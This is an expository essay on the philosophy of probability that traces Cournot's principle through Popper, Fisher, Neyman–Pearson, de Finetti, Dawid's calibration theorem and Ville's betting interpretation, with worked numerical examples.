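Yet physicists do give up probability hypotheses when the data fit them very poorly. Popper concluded that they must be following a methodological rule to treat highly improbable events as if the hypothesis prohibited them. In practice this is Cournot's principle, but Popper presented it as a convention of science, not a fact about nature. He gave particular weight to reproducible effects, which he thought scientists should not explain as a series of accidents. Relying on reproducible effects makes the rule safer, because chance is much less likely to produce the same misleading result in several independent experiments than in one.

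In a passage quoted in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin 2022), Popper asked, "Where are we to draw the line?" He was reluctant to name a number. We must also decide which improbable events to prohibit. The probability of exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.008. If we prohibited every prespecified event with a probability below 0.01, getting heads on exactly half the tosses could lead us to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

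Donald Gillies proposed a "falsifying rule" to deal with this. He wanted to link probability to experience through falsifiability instead of a definition of probability. His rule rejects a hypothesis only if the result belongs to a set of outcomes that is improbable as a whole and whose members are each improbable compared with the most likely outcome. Exactly 5,000 heads is the most likely outcome for a fair coin, so it can't count against the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but 5,200 heads can. In a fair lottery every ticket is equally likely to win, so no winning ticket falsifies the claim that the lottery is fair.

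This works well for coins. But every exact value of a continuous quantity has probability 0, so we have to compare probability densities, and these change if we record, say, the square of a length instead of the length. Genin reports the statistician Jerzy Neyman's objection that several conventions can satisfy the requirement of low probability and may conflict on every possible sample. The philosopher Michael Redhead later sharpened this objection.

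Genin's own response is to ask which hypotheses are falsifiable, rather than when we have falsified one. On one of his definitions, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for every positive threshold, there is a method that meets two conditions:

- For every sample size, it rejects the hypothesis with a probability no greater than the threshold if the hypothesis is true.
- As the sample grows, the probability that it rejects the hypothesis approaches 1 if the hypothesis is false.

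The hypothesis that a coin is fair is falsifiable in this sense, because longer series of tosses can reveal ever smaller biases. The hypothesis that the coin is biased is not falsifiable, because no finite series can rule out a bias too small for it to detect. People can therefore agree on which hypotheses are testable without agreeing on a threshold, but they still have to choose a threshold to decide whether 5,200 heads refute the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

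### A rival that makes the event even less likely

Fisher's disjunction involves only one hypothesis, and this can lead to absurd conclusions. Reznikov takes an example from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. A randomly chosen American citizen is extremely unlikely to be the president. If the person chosen turns out to be the president, we should apparently reject the hypothesis that the person is a citizen, even though only a citizen can be president.

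The same problem arises when the event is possible under both hypotheses. Suppose an urn is one of two kinds, the first with one black ball in 1,000 and the second with one in 10,000. We draw a ball and it is black. The first model gave this event probability 0.001, so someone who rules out events of probability 0.001 or less would reject that model. But the second model gave the event probability 0.0001, so the black ball favours the first model by 10 to 1, and the test has rejected the better of the two.

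Bayesian statisticians avoid this mistake by starting with a probability for each model. They multiply the odds between the two models by the ratio of the event's probabilities under them. If the urns were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the first, which gives it a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. This calculation requires initial probabilities but no threshold.

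Neyman and Egon Pearson avoided using these probabilities by choosing a better event. Their tests decide in advance which outcomes will lead us to accept a hypothesis and which will lead us to reject it (Mayo 1992). They wanted rejection to be improbable if the hypothesis is true and as probable as possible if the rival is true. By this standard, rejecting the first urn when we draw a black ball is a bad test, because we would reject that urn ten times as often when we have it as when we don't.

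We can't distinguish the urns well from a single draw. But suppose we make 10,000 draws, replacing the ball each time, and reject the first model if we draw a black ball three times or fewer. We will reject the first model with probability about 0.01 if it is true and about 0.98 if the second model is true.

Given these responses, Cournot's principle still holds as a rule for prediction, but it is not a sufficient reason to reject a model. Before the single draw, a black ball had a probability of at most 0.001 whichever urn we had, so it was sensible to predict that we would not draw one. The prediction was wrong. If we are sure that only two urns are possible, we have to accept that a rare event happened and keep the first model as the more likely one.

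We are seldom so sure. Suppose we had given a 0.001 probability to somebody having secretly swapped our urn for one in which half the balls are black, and had divided the rest equally between the original two urns. After drawing a black ball, we would give the swapped urn and the first urn a probability of about 48% each and the second urn about 5%, so the improbable event was a good reason to look for a third explanation.

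A Bayesian can do this calculation only after somebody has thought of the third urn. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)*, significance tests are appropriate when we can't calculate the probability of the result under the alternatives. Some Bayesians use them this way too. Genin quotes Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who check Bayesian models using extreme p-values and place this practice in Popper's tradition.

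The Neyman–Pearson approach also depends on which alternatives we consider. The best test for a bias towards heads rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair when there are too many heads, but it almost never detects a bias towards tails. Genin notes that usually no test is best against every alternative, and that Gillies objected to restricting the alternatives artificially. Even a good test's error probability of 0.01 is only a probability within the model, so we still need Cournot's principle to rely on the test.

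Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, argues that the two approaches are complementary in practice. That seems right for the urns. Neyman and Pearson's method is better for choosing between models we have already stated, while Fisher's can indicate that none of them is right.

### Comparisons chosen after seeing the figures

By Cournot's time, statisticians had extended Arbuthnot's work on the ratio of boys to girls at birth. In 1830 the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson studied about ten million French births and concluded that boys made up a smaller share of illegitimate births than of legitimate ones, and that the difference was too large to be due to chance. Others began to look for similar differences between other groups.

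In 1843 Cournot explained what was wrong with this search, in a passage that Shafer translates. A statistician can divide births by whether the parents are married, by whether they live in the town or the country, by season, by the child's place in the family, or by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion. The number of possible groupings is unlimited. As the statistician tries more of them, it becomes more likely that at least one will show a striking difference by chance.

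The usual 5% threshold shows how quickly this happens. Suppose somebody tries 20 independent groupings and there are no real differences in any of them. Each test has probability 0.95 of correctly finding nothing, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

At Cournot's own threshold of 1 in 20,000, the same search has a probability of only about 0.001 of a false alarm, and about 20,500 groupings would be needed to raise that probability to 0.64. Another solution, which follows from the bound mε, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 for each of the 20.

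This correction requires knowing how many groupings the statistician tried. Cournot saw that readers usually don't know, because the unsuccessful attempts "leave no trace". He thought the probability of the result has an objective meaning only for the person who made the search. Everyone else has to judge whether the grouping seems important enough to have been an obvious one to try. A difference between town and country deserves more attention than one between the third children of bakers and the third children of tailors. Cournot did not think anyone could express this judgement as a number.

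Later statisticians encountered the same problem when they had to decide whether to discard an unusual measurement. In 1863 the American astronomer William Chauvenet suggested a rule that, for 100 measurements, discards the one furthest from the average if the probability of a given measurement being that far away is below 1/200. The rule is unlikely to discard any particular good measurement, but when all 100 are good, the probability that it will discard one of them is about 39%.

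The British economist Francis Edgeworth, who had read Cournot, wrote in 1887 that the number of measurements must affect the decision, though he found this paradoxical. The same extreme measurement is more suspicious in a set of ten than in a set of a thousand, because the relevant event is that the most extreme measurement lies that far out, and this becomes more probable as the set grows.

The British physicist Gilbert Walker, who worked as a meteorologist in India, made a similar criticism of people who looked for cycles in the weather. They calculated the strength of many possible cycles and then tested the strongest. The standard test gave a probability of e⁻ʰ that chance alone would make a cycle at least h times as strong as expected. For h = 5 this is about 0.007. But the probability that the strongest of 100 independent cycles would reach that level is 1 − (1 − e⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.49.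 In 1922 Walker used this kind of correction against William Beveridge, a British civil servant who claimed to have found cycles in wheat prices. Beveridge accepted the point but changed the assumptions of Walker's calculation, and his cycles remained significant.

Fisher did not mention the problem in his manual at first. In the preface to the 1936 edition he cautiously suggested a threshold such as 0.1% for results selected from many. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is then about 0.02. But researchers often follow up whatever looks interesting, and can't say afterwards how many other tests they would have tried.

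The American statistician John Tukey therefore distinguished exploratory analysis, which looks for possible effects, from confirmatory analysis, which tests them. If an exploratory study suggests that boys are more common among winter births, we can specify that difference in advance and test it on next year's births. It doesn't matter how many groupings we tried in the first study, because we didn't use the new figures to choose the hypothesis. Shafer supports this approach and also recommends replacing p-values with bets against the model.

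New data do not help if the model used to calculate the probability is wrong. Laplace combined the available measurements of Jupiter's mass relative to the Sun's and said one could bet a million to one that the true ratio lay within the limits he gave. Five years after his death, the astronomer George Biddell Airy showed that it was well outside them. If we apply Cournot's principle, we should reject Laplace's model. The mistake could have been in his assumptions about measurement error, in the measurements themselves or in the arithmetic, and we cannot tell which from the improbability of the result.

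## De Finetti: probability as belief, with no bridge to build

Lévy began with a person's judgement that heads and tails are equally likely, and used Cournot's principle to turn it into an objective probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who had spoken against collectives at Geneva, also began with personal judgement, but he thought that a probability is one person's degree of belief and that a coin has no probability of its own. If he was right, we don't need a bridge principle, because there is no objective probability to connect to observed events.

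### Probabilities as betting prices

De Finetti thought that a concept has no meaning until we know how to check statements about it in practice. *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* quotes his example of simultaneity, which seemed perfectly clear until Einstein replaced it with a procedure using light signals. De Finetti used betting as the procedure for probability.

If a ticket pays €1 when a coin lands heads, a person's probability of heads is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If someone prices heads and tails at €0.60 each, an opponent can sell them both tickets for €1.20 and pay back only €1. If both prices are €0.40, the opponent can buy both tickets instead and gain €0.20. The two prices must therefore add up to €1. Prices are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose.

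The same reasoning about bets gives all the axioms for finitely many events, the same axioms Kolmogorov had obtained from frequencies. It does not give countable additivity, as Vovk (2024) notes in *The diachronic Bayesian*, and de Finetti did not adopt that axiom.

### The "so called principle of Cournot"

In de Finetti's theory, "practically certain" just means believed to a high degree. Someone who gives an event probability 10⁻⁶ is already almost sure that it will not happen, so Cournot's principle adds nothing. Shafer reports that de Finetti did not really object to acting as if such an event will not happen, but did object to treating this as a principle outside the theory that connects it with the world, because he thought it a tautology.

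The regress that began with Bernoulli's theorem also ends immediately, because for de Finetti both probabilities in the theorem are degrees of belief. By the theorem, if a person holds the belief about single tosses and regards the tosses as independent, they should also hold the belief about the frequency.

De Finetti attended the 1949 conference in Paris at which Fréchet proposed the name "Cournot's principle". He attacked the "so called 'principle of Cournot'" in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), along with frequency definitions of probability and a common misreading of Neyman's tests. He argued that all three were attempts to draw conclusions from data without starting from anybody's beliefs. He compared this to trying to build a perpetual motion machine, and thought the attempts differed only in how they hid the flaw.

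In his example, every object in a series is defective, and a factory inspector accepts every hundredth one and rejects the others. Only 1% of the decisions are wrong, which satisfies a guarantee that errors will not exceed 1% in the long run. But every accepted object is defective. To know how far we can trust an acceptance, we need some opinion about how common defective objects are.

This is a good objection to using a small error rate as a degree of belief in a particular conclusion. The charge of tautology is less convincing. If I give an event a tiny probability, it is a tautology that I am nearly sure it won't happen. But when Lévy or Kolmogorov applied the principle to a model of a coin, the tiny probability came from the model, and the claim that the event would not happen was about the coin and could be false. De Finetti makes the principle a tautology by allowing only the probabilities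 that a person already believes.

De Finetti applied the same idea to laws of nature. In *Probabilism*, he describes their practical consequences as events that we expect with practical certainty. He thought these were just as useful to us without calling the laws "true", which he considered meaningless. This also gives him a reply to Lévy's argument from Kepler, since he can agree that we are right to rely on elliptical orbits and still say that we are only describing what we expect.

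### Forecasts and predictions

De Finetti had already drawn Shafer's distinction between forecasts and predictions in his 1970 treatise on probability, where he called them *previsione* and *predizione*. The published English edition translated *previsione* with the odd word "prevision". De Finetti associated predictions with self-proclaimed magicians and prophets, and with experts. He thought that adding "perhaps" or "I believe" to a prediction did not help unless the speaker also gave a probability.

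De Finetti used the word "forecast" for both expected values and probabilities. A forecast in this sense leaves the outcome uncertain. If I believe a coin is fair, my forecast for 10,000 tosses is 5,000 heads, though I would bet heavily against exactly 5,000. I can also say that I am at least 99% sure the number will be between 4,500 and 5,500. A follower of Cournot's principle then drops the 99% and says that the number will be in that range. De Finetti considered this last step illegitimate because it presents a guess as knowledge.

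Stopping at forecasts avoids the lottery paradox, because we can give every ticket a high probability of losing without predicting that it will lose. The disadvantage, as with von Kries's position, is that no result, not even 9,000 heads, contradicts a forecast.

### Frequencies without objective chances

If coins have no probabilities, it is unclear why seeing 70 heads in 100 tosses should make anyone expect more heads. Statisticians usually say that the coin has a constant but unknown probability of landing heads, which the tosses help us estimate. De Finetti could not say this, so he replaced the unknown probability with a condition on a person's beliefs.

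A person's beliefs about a series of tosses are *exchangeable* if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. For three tosses, HHT, HTH and THH must be equally probable, and so must HTT, THT and TTH. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. If we draw a coin from the bag containing one with probability 0.45 of heads and another with 0.55, and toss it twice, HT and TH each have probability 0.2475, so order doesn't matter. But HH has probability 0.2525, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give, because a head makes it slightly more likely that we drew the 0.55 coin.

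De Finetti's representation theorem concerns beliefs that are exchangeable however long the series. It says that such a person bets exactly like someone who thinks that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability θ of heads, that the tosses are independent once θ is given, and that θ itself has some distribution F. In the form given by the British statistician Philip Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, the probability of a particular sequence of n tosses with r heads is

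P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ).

For the bag of two coins, F puts half its weight on 0.45 and half on 0.55. The theorem also lets us start with beliefs about the tosses alone and introduce θ as a convenient way to write them down, so neither the bag nor θ has to be real.

The condition "however long the series" is necessary. If a box contains one white and one black ball and we draw both, the two possible orders are equally likely, so our beliefs are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws could rule out two balls of the same colour. The theorem does not apply because the series ends after two draws.

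Now suppose that F is uniform, so that every value of θ between 0 and 1 has equal weight. This is the same as thinking that, in 100 tosses, each possible number of heads from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101. After a particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is the probability of that sequence followed by a head, divided by the probability of the sequence. Since ∫₀¹ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, this is

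(71! × 30!/102!) ÷ (70! × 30!/101!) = 71/102 ≈ 0.696.

So the person now expects heads with a probability close to the observed frequency of 0.7. Someone else may start out fairly confident that the coin is fair, with the beliefs the first person would have after seeing 99 heads and 99 tails. After the same 100 tosses, this second person's probability of heads is 170/300, or about 0.567. After 10,000 tosses in total, with 7,000 heads, the two probabilities are 0.700 and 0.696. Such convergence requires only mild restrictions on the starting beliefs, and de Finetti thought it explains why people with different opinions can often agree about data.

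De Finetti did not think that a uniform F represents having no opinion. He pointed out that not knowing the temperature is different from believing it is zero degrees, and that zero degrees in Celsius is a different temperature from zero degrees in Fahrenheit.

This is the most impressive part of his theory, because it explains why frequencies matter without defining probability as frequency, and why they sometimes don't determine the probability. Dawid asks for the probability that a student called Thomas will fail a statistics exam. We could look at how often Thomas fails other exams, or at how often other students fail statistics. A frequentist has to choose between these rates or deny, as von Mises would, that Thomas has a probability of failing. For de Finetti, both rates are evidence, and somebody has to judge how to combine them.

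### Small probabilities and large losses

De Finetti's theory also makes it easier to see when ignoring small probabilities is dangerous. He complained that statisticians spoke of "accepting" a hypothesis when they were really choosing an action. The right action depends on what we stand to lose as well as on what we believe, so we may believe a hypothesis and still have reason not to act on it.

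Suppose a factory has probability 10⁻⁶ of exploding this year, and an explosion would cost €10⁹. The expected cost is

10⁻⁶ × €10⁹ = €1,000.

A safety valve that removes the risk for €500 a year is worth buying. But Borel called a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, and he wrote that we must act "in all circumstances" as if negligible events were impossible. An owner who followed this advice would not buy the valve.

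No fixed threshold solves this problem. A precaution that costs c and prevents a loss L is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the loss exceeds c/L. With c = €500, the break-even probability is 1/2 for a loss of €1,000, 1 in 2,000 for a loss of €1 million, and 1 in 2 million for a loss of €1 billion. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the risk that a man of fifty-six will die within a day, also fails. An insurer who treated this risk as zero and gave 10,000 such men free cover of €100,000 each would pay out an average of €100,000 a day.

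So Cournot's principle is a bad general rule for action. Its defenders can reply that they need it only to say what a probability model means and how to test it. If an engineer's model gives the explosion a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the factory explodes, we have good reason to reject the model. We can test the model this way and still buy the valve beforehand, especially as the model may be wrong.

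This reply works, but defenders who exclude decisions like this one can no longer justify moral certainty by how people have to act, as Bernoulli and Buffon did. They also have to admit that there are odds at which they would refuse to bet on "this will not happen." De Finetti would say that they therefore don't fully believe it.

### Coherent beliefs that are wrong

The main objection to de Finetti is that coherence is too easy to achieve. A forecaster in a desert could give rain a probability of 0.9 every day and treat the days as independent. These beliefs satisfy all the axioms, and no combination of bets is certain to win against them. If it then rains on 300 of the next 10,000 days, the forecaster has seen a period so dry that they had given it a probability below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, which is smaller than any threshold Borel proposed. But the coherent probability of rain tomorrow is still 0.9,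 because the forecaster believes the days are independent.

Vovk therefore distinguishes coherence from a stronger property he calls agreement with reality. The desert forecaster is coherent but lacks this stronger property. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, admires de Finetti's theory but accepts that it needs a further link with the world to be more than a branch of psychology.

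Exchangeable beliefs can fail in a similar way. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses, starting with heads. Someone with a uniform F gives heads a probability of 501/1,002, or ½, on the next toss, because exchangeability makes the order irrelevant. Anyone who noticed the pattern would expect heads. If the person had given strict alternation starting with heads a prior probability of one in a million, 30 tosses would have brought the odds to about 4,800 to 1 in its favour. But this works only if the person has thought of alternation beforehand, just as a Bayesian has to think of the third urn before drawing the black ball.

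Dawid quotes de Finetti as saying in 1962 that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, but that comparing probabilities with actual events may still influence "my further judgment". Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that the usual objections to de Finetti's view are largely unfounded because they overlook central parts of his philosophy, in which probabilities are instruments rather than descriptions of the world.

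But instruments can work badly, so what should make the desert forecaster notice? Updating the original beliefs in the usual way leaves the probability of rain at 0.9, so the forecaster has to abandon them instead. The obvious reason to do so is that something happened that had a tiny probability under them, which is Cournot's principle used as a test. De Finetti could reply that no sensible person was ever so sure that the days were independent. This is probably true, but then the announced probabilities were not the forecaster's real beliefs, and we still need a reason to reject them.

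### Dawid's calibration theorem

One way to compare forecasts with events is to check their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance of rain. Dawid illustrates this with 14 made-up forecasts:

| Forecast | How often the event happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 2 times | 0% |
| 30% | 1 of 3 times | 33% |
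| 40% | 1 of 3 times | 33% |
| 50% | 2 of 2 times | 100% |
| 60% | 3 of 4 times | 75% |

Fourteen forecasts are too few to show much. Dawid also gives the record of 2,820 real forecasts of rain or snow in Chicago between 1972 and 1976, which were very well calibrated.

It would help de Finetti if coherent forecasters were always well calibrated, and Dawid proved something that sounds like this. Let P be any coherent set of beliefs about an endless series of days (countably additive, for this theorem). Each morning the forecaster announces πᵢ, the probability under P of rain on day i given the weather so far. Let xᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Then, with probability 1 under P,

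(x₁ + … + x_N)/N − (π₁ + … + π_N)/N → 0 as N → ∞.

The same is true if we look at only some of the days, provided that we choose each day using only earlier weather and that we choose infinitely many. We could pick the days that follow two wet days, or those on which the forecast is above 0.6. This extends von Mises's selection rules to probabilities that change from day to day, and it makes the test stricter. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always says 0.5 passes the overall test but fails it on the days that follow a wet day.

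A finite version is easy to prove and does not need countable additivity. Under P, the error xᵢ − πᵢ has mean 0 whatever happened earlier, so the errors on different days are uncorrelated and their variances add. Each variance is at most ¼. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P(|average outcome − average forecast| > ε) ≤ 1/(4Nε²),

which is the bound that we had for independent coin tosses, although the days need not be independent. Over 10,000 days, every coherent forecaster must be at least 99% sure that the average forecast will be within 0.05 of the share of wet days.

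The P in this result is the forecaster's own probability. The theorem therefore shows only that coherent forecasters are confident of being well calibrated, as the desert forecaster was, and they may be wrong. Dawid makes the same point about the representation theorem. Someone with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that the frequency of heads will converge to a limit, but this certainty "could be quite out of touch with reality".

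The theorem's probability of 1, or close to 1, also has to be interpreted. If it is only a degree of belief, the theorem describes the forecaster's state of mind. To conclude that the forecaster was wrong, we have to treat poor calibration as something that P ruled out. Dawid does this explicitly, using what he calls a "Borel criterion", an event that we specify in advance and to which the theory gives probability 1. If the event does not happen, he regards the theory as falsified. He agrees with de Finetti that probabilities do not exist in the physical world, but he thinks that a theory containing them can still be wrong about that world. Cournot's principle therefore doesn't require objective chances.

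Dawid admits that his criterion has a serious practical difficulty: checking it typically takes infinitely many observations. With 10,000 days we can use only the finite version and, like Bernoulli, have to act on a probability of 0.99 instead of 1.

The criterion also can't test a single forecast. Suppose one model gives heads probability 0.5 on every toss, and another gives it 0.9 on the first toss and 0.5 on every later one. Both assign probability 1 to the same events, so no Borel criterion can distinguish them. De Finetti can at least interpret the 0.9 as meaning that somebody would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first toss lands heads.

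## Processes that run only once: replacing improbable events with bets

The Dow Jones average, an index of American share prices, began in 1896. A model of share prices may assign a probability of 0.001 to the index losing 95% of its value at some point between then and now. This probability can't be the frequency of such losses over many repetitions, because the period happened only once.

Kolmogorov's Principle A does not help here, because it requires conditions that we can repeat. We may be able to return a particle in a liquid to its starting point and watch it again, but we can't repeat a century of trading.

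### Doob leaves the meaning to users

Joseph Doob's 1953 book *Stochastic Processes* made probabilities for whole histories a standard part of the theory. A stochastic process is a collection of random quantities, one for each moment. Doob treated each outcome as a complete path, such as the value of the index at every moment since 1896, and showed how to construct satisfactory probability measures on sets of paths. He also introduced filtrations, growing collections of events that represent what an observer knows at each moment. *Doob a half-century on*, an article for the book's fiftieth anniversary, calls the book's influence "profound and continuing".

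Doob did not explain what the probability of a path means. Shafer reports that Doob told von Mises in a 1940 debate that people who apply the theory should combine experiments with reasoning based on both theory and experience. This advice does not explain how to interpret the 0.001, though it is sensible for a working statistician.

Cournot's principle can be applied to a process that runs only once, because its strong form needs only one trial. Suppose a model gives a very small probability to an index losing 95% of its value. If the model is right, the loss will not happen, and if it does happen, we should give up the model. Shafer notes that people already test models of stochastic processes this way. He thinks Doob might have settled on this answer if Hitler had not ravaged Paris and Doob had been Lévy's colleague there.

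Instead, the principle dropped out of probability textbooks. The last one in which Shafer has found it is Hans Richter's, published in German in 1956. Michel Loève's 1955 book leaves it out, as Gnedenko's earlier book did.

Shafer blames the upheavals of the 1930s and 1940s for much of this. Leadership in probability passed from Paris to Moscow and the United States. In Moscow, philosophical discussion could be dangerous, and Kolmogorov kept his remarks on the subject short. According to his student Vladimir Arnol'd, he feared the authorities until his last day. American mathematicians often had little patience with philosophy. In France, the Bourbaki group, which was rebuilding mathematics on abstract structures, looked down on probability theory. Rudolf Carnap, Hans Reichenbach and von Mises emigrated to the United States, where they published treatises on probability in English that do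 not mention Cournot's principle.

Shafer and Vovk concede that people who find the principle useless or incoherent may need no further explanation for its decline. But the main objection, that improbable events can happen, was many decades old by then and had not stopped Borel or Lévy from accepting the principle. So the change in who discussed probability, and in what language, probably mattered.

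After Cournot's principle disappeared, many scientists came to think of probabilities as belonging to a hidden "chance mechanism" that produces the data. Neyman suggested in 1960 that every serious contemporary study was about such a mechanism. Shafer objects that this view leaves no room for events without probabilities, whose existence Kolmogorov, Keynes and Fisher had all recognised.

### Ville's gambler returns

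Doob took one of his main tools, the martingale, from Jean Ville's 1939 book, which he had reviewed. Ville's theory does connect a single history with its probabilities, but Doob defined the martingale without Ville's gambler. In Doob's version, a martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given the past, always equals the present value.

Ville had introduced betting strategies to close the gap he had found in von Mises's collectives. In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, a translation of a 1955 account, Ville (2009) recalls being struck by Laplace's remark about a coin biased towards an unknown side. If the coin comes from the earlier bag of two coins, with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55 of heads, a bet on the first toss at even odds has no advantage. But two heads in a row have probability 0.2525. A gambler who stakes $1 on heads and, after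 a win, leaves the $2 on heads ends with either $4 or nothing, and with $1.01 on average. So by letting the stakes depend on earlier results, the gambler can profit on average without knowing which side the coin favours.

Ville's theorem concerns a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each toss of a fair coin at even odds. The gambler may stake any part of the current capital on either side but may never go into debt. For every ε between 0 and 1:

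- Whatever the strategy, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε.
- For any event with probability at most ε, some strategy brings the capital to at least 1/ε if the event happens.

To prove the bound on the gambler's success, we change the strategy so that the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches 1/ε. Because each bet is fair, the average capital over all 2ⁿ sequences of n tosses is still 1. If the gambler has stopped in a share q of these sequences, those sequences contribute at least q/ε to the average. The others contribute at least 0 because the gambler is never in debt, so q/ε is at most 1 and q is at most ε. The bound is the same for every n, so by countable additivity it also holds for an endless series of tosses.

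For the converse, let E be an event that depends on the first n tosses and has probability ε. The gambler chooses the stakes so that, after any results so far, the capital is

P(E, given the results so far)/ε.

This is possible because the probability of E before a toss is the average of its two possible values after the toss, and capital follows the same rule when the bets are fair. The capital starts at ε/ε = 1. At the end, the probability of E is 1 or 0, so the capital is 1/ε if E has happened and 0 if not.

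The event "at least two heads in three tosses" has probability ½. A head on the first toss raises its probability to ¾ and a tail lowers it to ¼, so the capital must become 1.5 or 0.5, and the gambler stakes 0.5 on heads. After two heads, the event has happened, and the gambler stops with 2. After one head and one tail, the capital is 1, and the gambler stakes all of it on heads.

For Bernoulli's theorem, there is a strategy simple enough to carry out by hand. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin 10,000 times. Before each toss, the gambler bets on whichever side is ahead and stakes the size of its lead divided by 5,000. After k tosses with a lead of L, the capital is

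(L² + 10,000 − k)/10,000.

The gambler's capital starts at 1, is never negative, and ends at L²/10,000, where L is the lead. If the frequency of heads is 0.55 or more, or 0.45 or less, the lead is at least 1,000 and the gambler has at least 100. This expresses the bound of 0.01 from Chebyshev's inequality as a bet.

### The betting form of Cournot's principle

We can now state the principle for betting strategies instead of events. A strategy that is chosen in advance and never risks debt will not multiply its starting capital by a large factor. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, calls this Ville's principle. By Ville's theorem, it is equivalent to Cournot's principle when every event in question has a probability. Ruling out events with probability at most 0.001 is then equivalent to ruling out strategies that multiply their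 capital by 1,000.

De Finetti's coherence requirement allowed the desert forecaster to keep giving rain a probability of 0.9. Ville's principle adds a claim about what will happen, so observed outcomes can be evidence against such probabilities. Someone who bets against the forecaster as if rain had probability ½ multiplies their capital by 0.5/0.1 = 5 on each dry day and by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 on each wet day. After ten dry days in a row, a capital of 1 grows to almost ten million.

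Shafer develops betting into a general method of testing in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). The betting score is the factor by which the bettor has multiplied the money at risk. He suggests that a score of 5 may deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

Suppose we suspect that a supposedly fair coin has probability 0.6 of heads. We stake a fifth of our capital on heads at every toss, so each head multiplies the capital by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, we have

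1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5.

If we go on and reach 120 heads in 200 tosses, we have about 56. If only half of the first 100 tosses are heads, we are left with 0.13.

The factors are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so the score is the probability of the record under the suspected bias divided by its probability under the fair-coin model. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Shafer shows that the score of every bet against a fully specified model is a likelihood ratio. If a bet costs 1 and pays S(y) for outcome y, then S(y) times the model's probability of y defines another probability distribution, and the score is the probability of y under that distribution divided by its probability under the model.

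If the coin has probability 0.6 of heads, a stake of one fifth maximises the average logarithm of the capital. John Kelly proposed this criterion in 1956, and it makes more sense than maximising the average capital because successive scores multiply. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest average capital, about 83 million after 100 tosses, but this average comes entirely from the case of 100 heads in a row, which has a probability below 10⁻²². In every other case the bettor has nothing left.

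The same average indicates in advance what score the bet might reach. For 100 tosses it corresponds to a score of about 7.5, which Shafer calls the "implied target". Someone who hopes for a score of 100 should plan more tosses, because 100 tosses are unlikely to produce that score even if the suspicion is right.

### Testing a forecaster without a complete model

Cournot's principle applies to an event only if we have a probability for that event. A weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each morning does not say what they would have announced if last week's weather had been different. Without those hypothetical forecasts, we have no probability for a whole month's weather, so we cannot use the principle to rule out any month's weather as too improbable.

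A bettor needs only the prices on offer. Let pₙ be the forecast for day n, let yₙ be 1 if it rains and 0 if not, and let sₙ be the number of tickets that the bettor buys (negative if the bettor sells). The capital changes according to

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

The forecaster can choose each pₙ in any way, using any information. The bettor must choose sₙ before seeing yₙ and must never risk letting their capital fall below zero.

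The strategy for Bernoulli's theorem also works here, with a small adjustment to the stakes. If the average forecast over 10,000 days differs from the share of wet days by 0.05 or more, the bettor ends with at least 100. This gives the finite version of Dawid's calibration theorem without requiring the forecaster to have beliefs about whole sequences of days. Anyone who expects the bettor not to reach 100 must also expect the forecasts to be calibrated to within 0.05.

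Shafer and Vovk later built a theory of probability on this kind of game. They define an event's upper probability as, roughly, the smallest ε for which some strategy, without ever risking debt, turns 1 into at least 1/ε if the event happens. When everything has a price, this is the ordinary probability. When only a few things do, an event's upper probability may exceed its lower probability, which is 1 minus the upper probability that the event fails to happen. The theory can still rule out events whose upper probability is close to 0.

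Betting also lets a test continue as data arrive. Suppose one team obtains a score of 5, and a second team then thinks of an unplanned experiment. The second team can bet the capital of 5, and if it multiplies this by 6, the combined score is 30. An ordinary significance test does not allow this. Someone who applies a 5% test after every toss of a fair coin, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will eventually succeed with probability 1. But the probability that a bettor's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

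Losing bets count toward the score. A scientist who bets $1 on each of 20 separate effects, loses the first 19 bets and receives $20 from the last has only recovered the $20 invested, so the score is 1, not 20. If the scientist reports only the winning bet, readers are in the position Cournot described, where unsuccessful attempts leave no trace.

Dividing capital also gives a practical measure of simplicity. A bettor with many suspicions can divide the starting capital among several strategies, giving larger shares to simpler ones. A strategy that receives a thousandth of the capital must multiply it by 100,000 to bring the total to 100 times the starting capital. For the same reason, someone who buys every ticket in a fair lottery only gets the money back, so the lottery paradox gives this bettor no advantage. Setting the shares in advance accounts for complexity without measuring it by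 the length of a computer program. But the bettor still has to decide which strategies are simple, and people may reasonably disagree about the shares.

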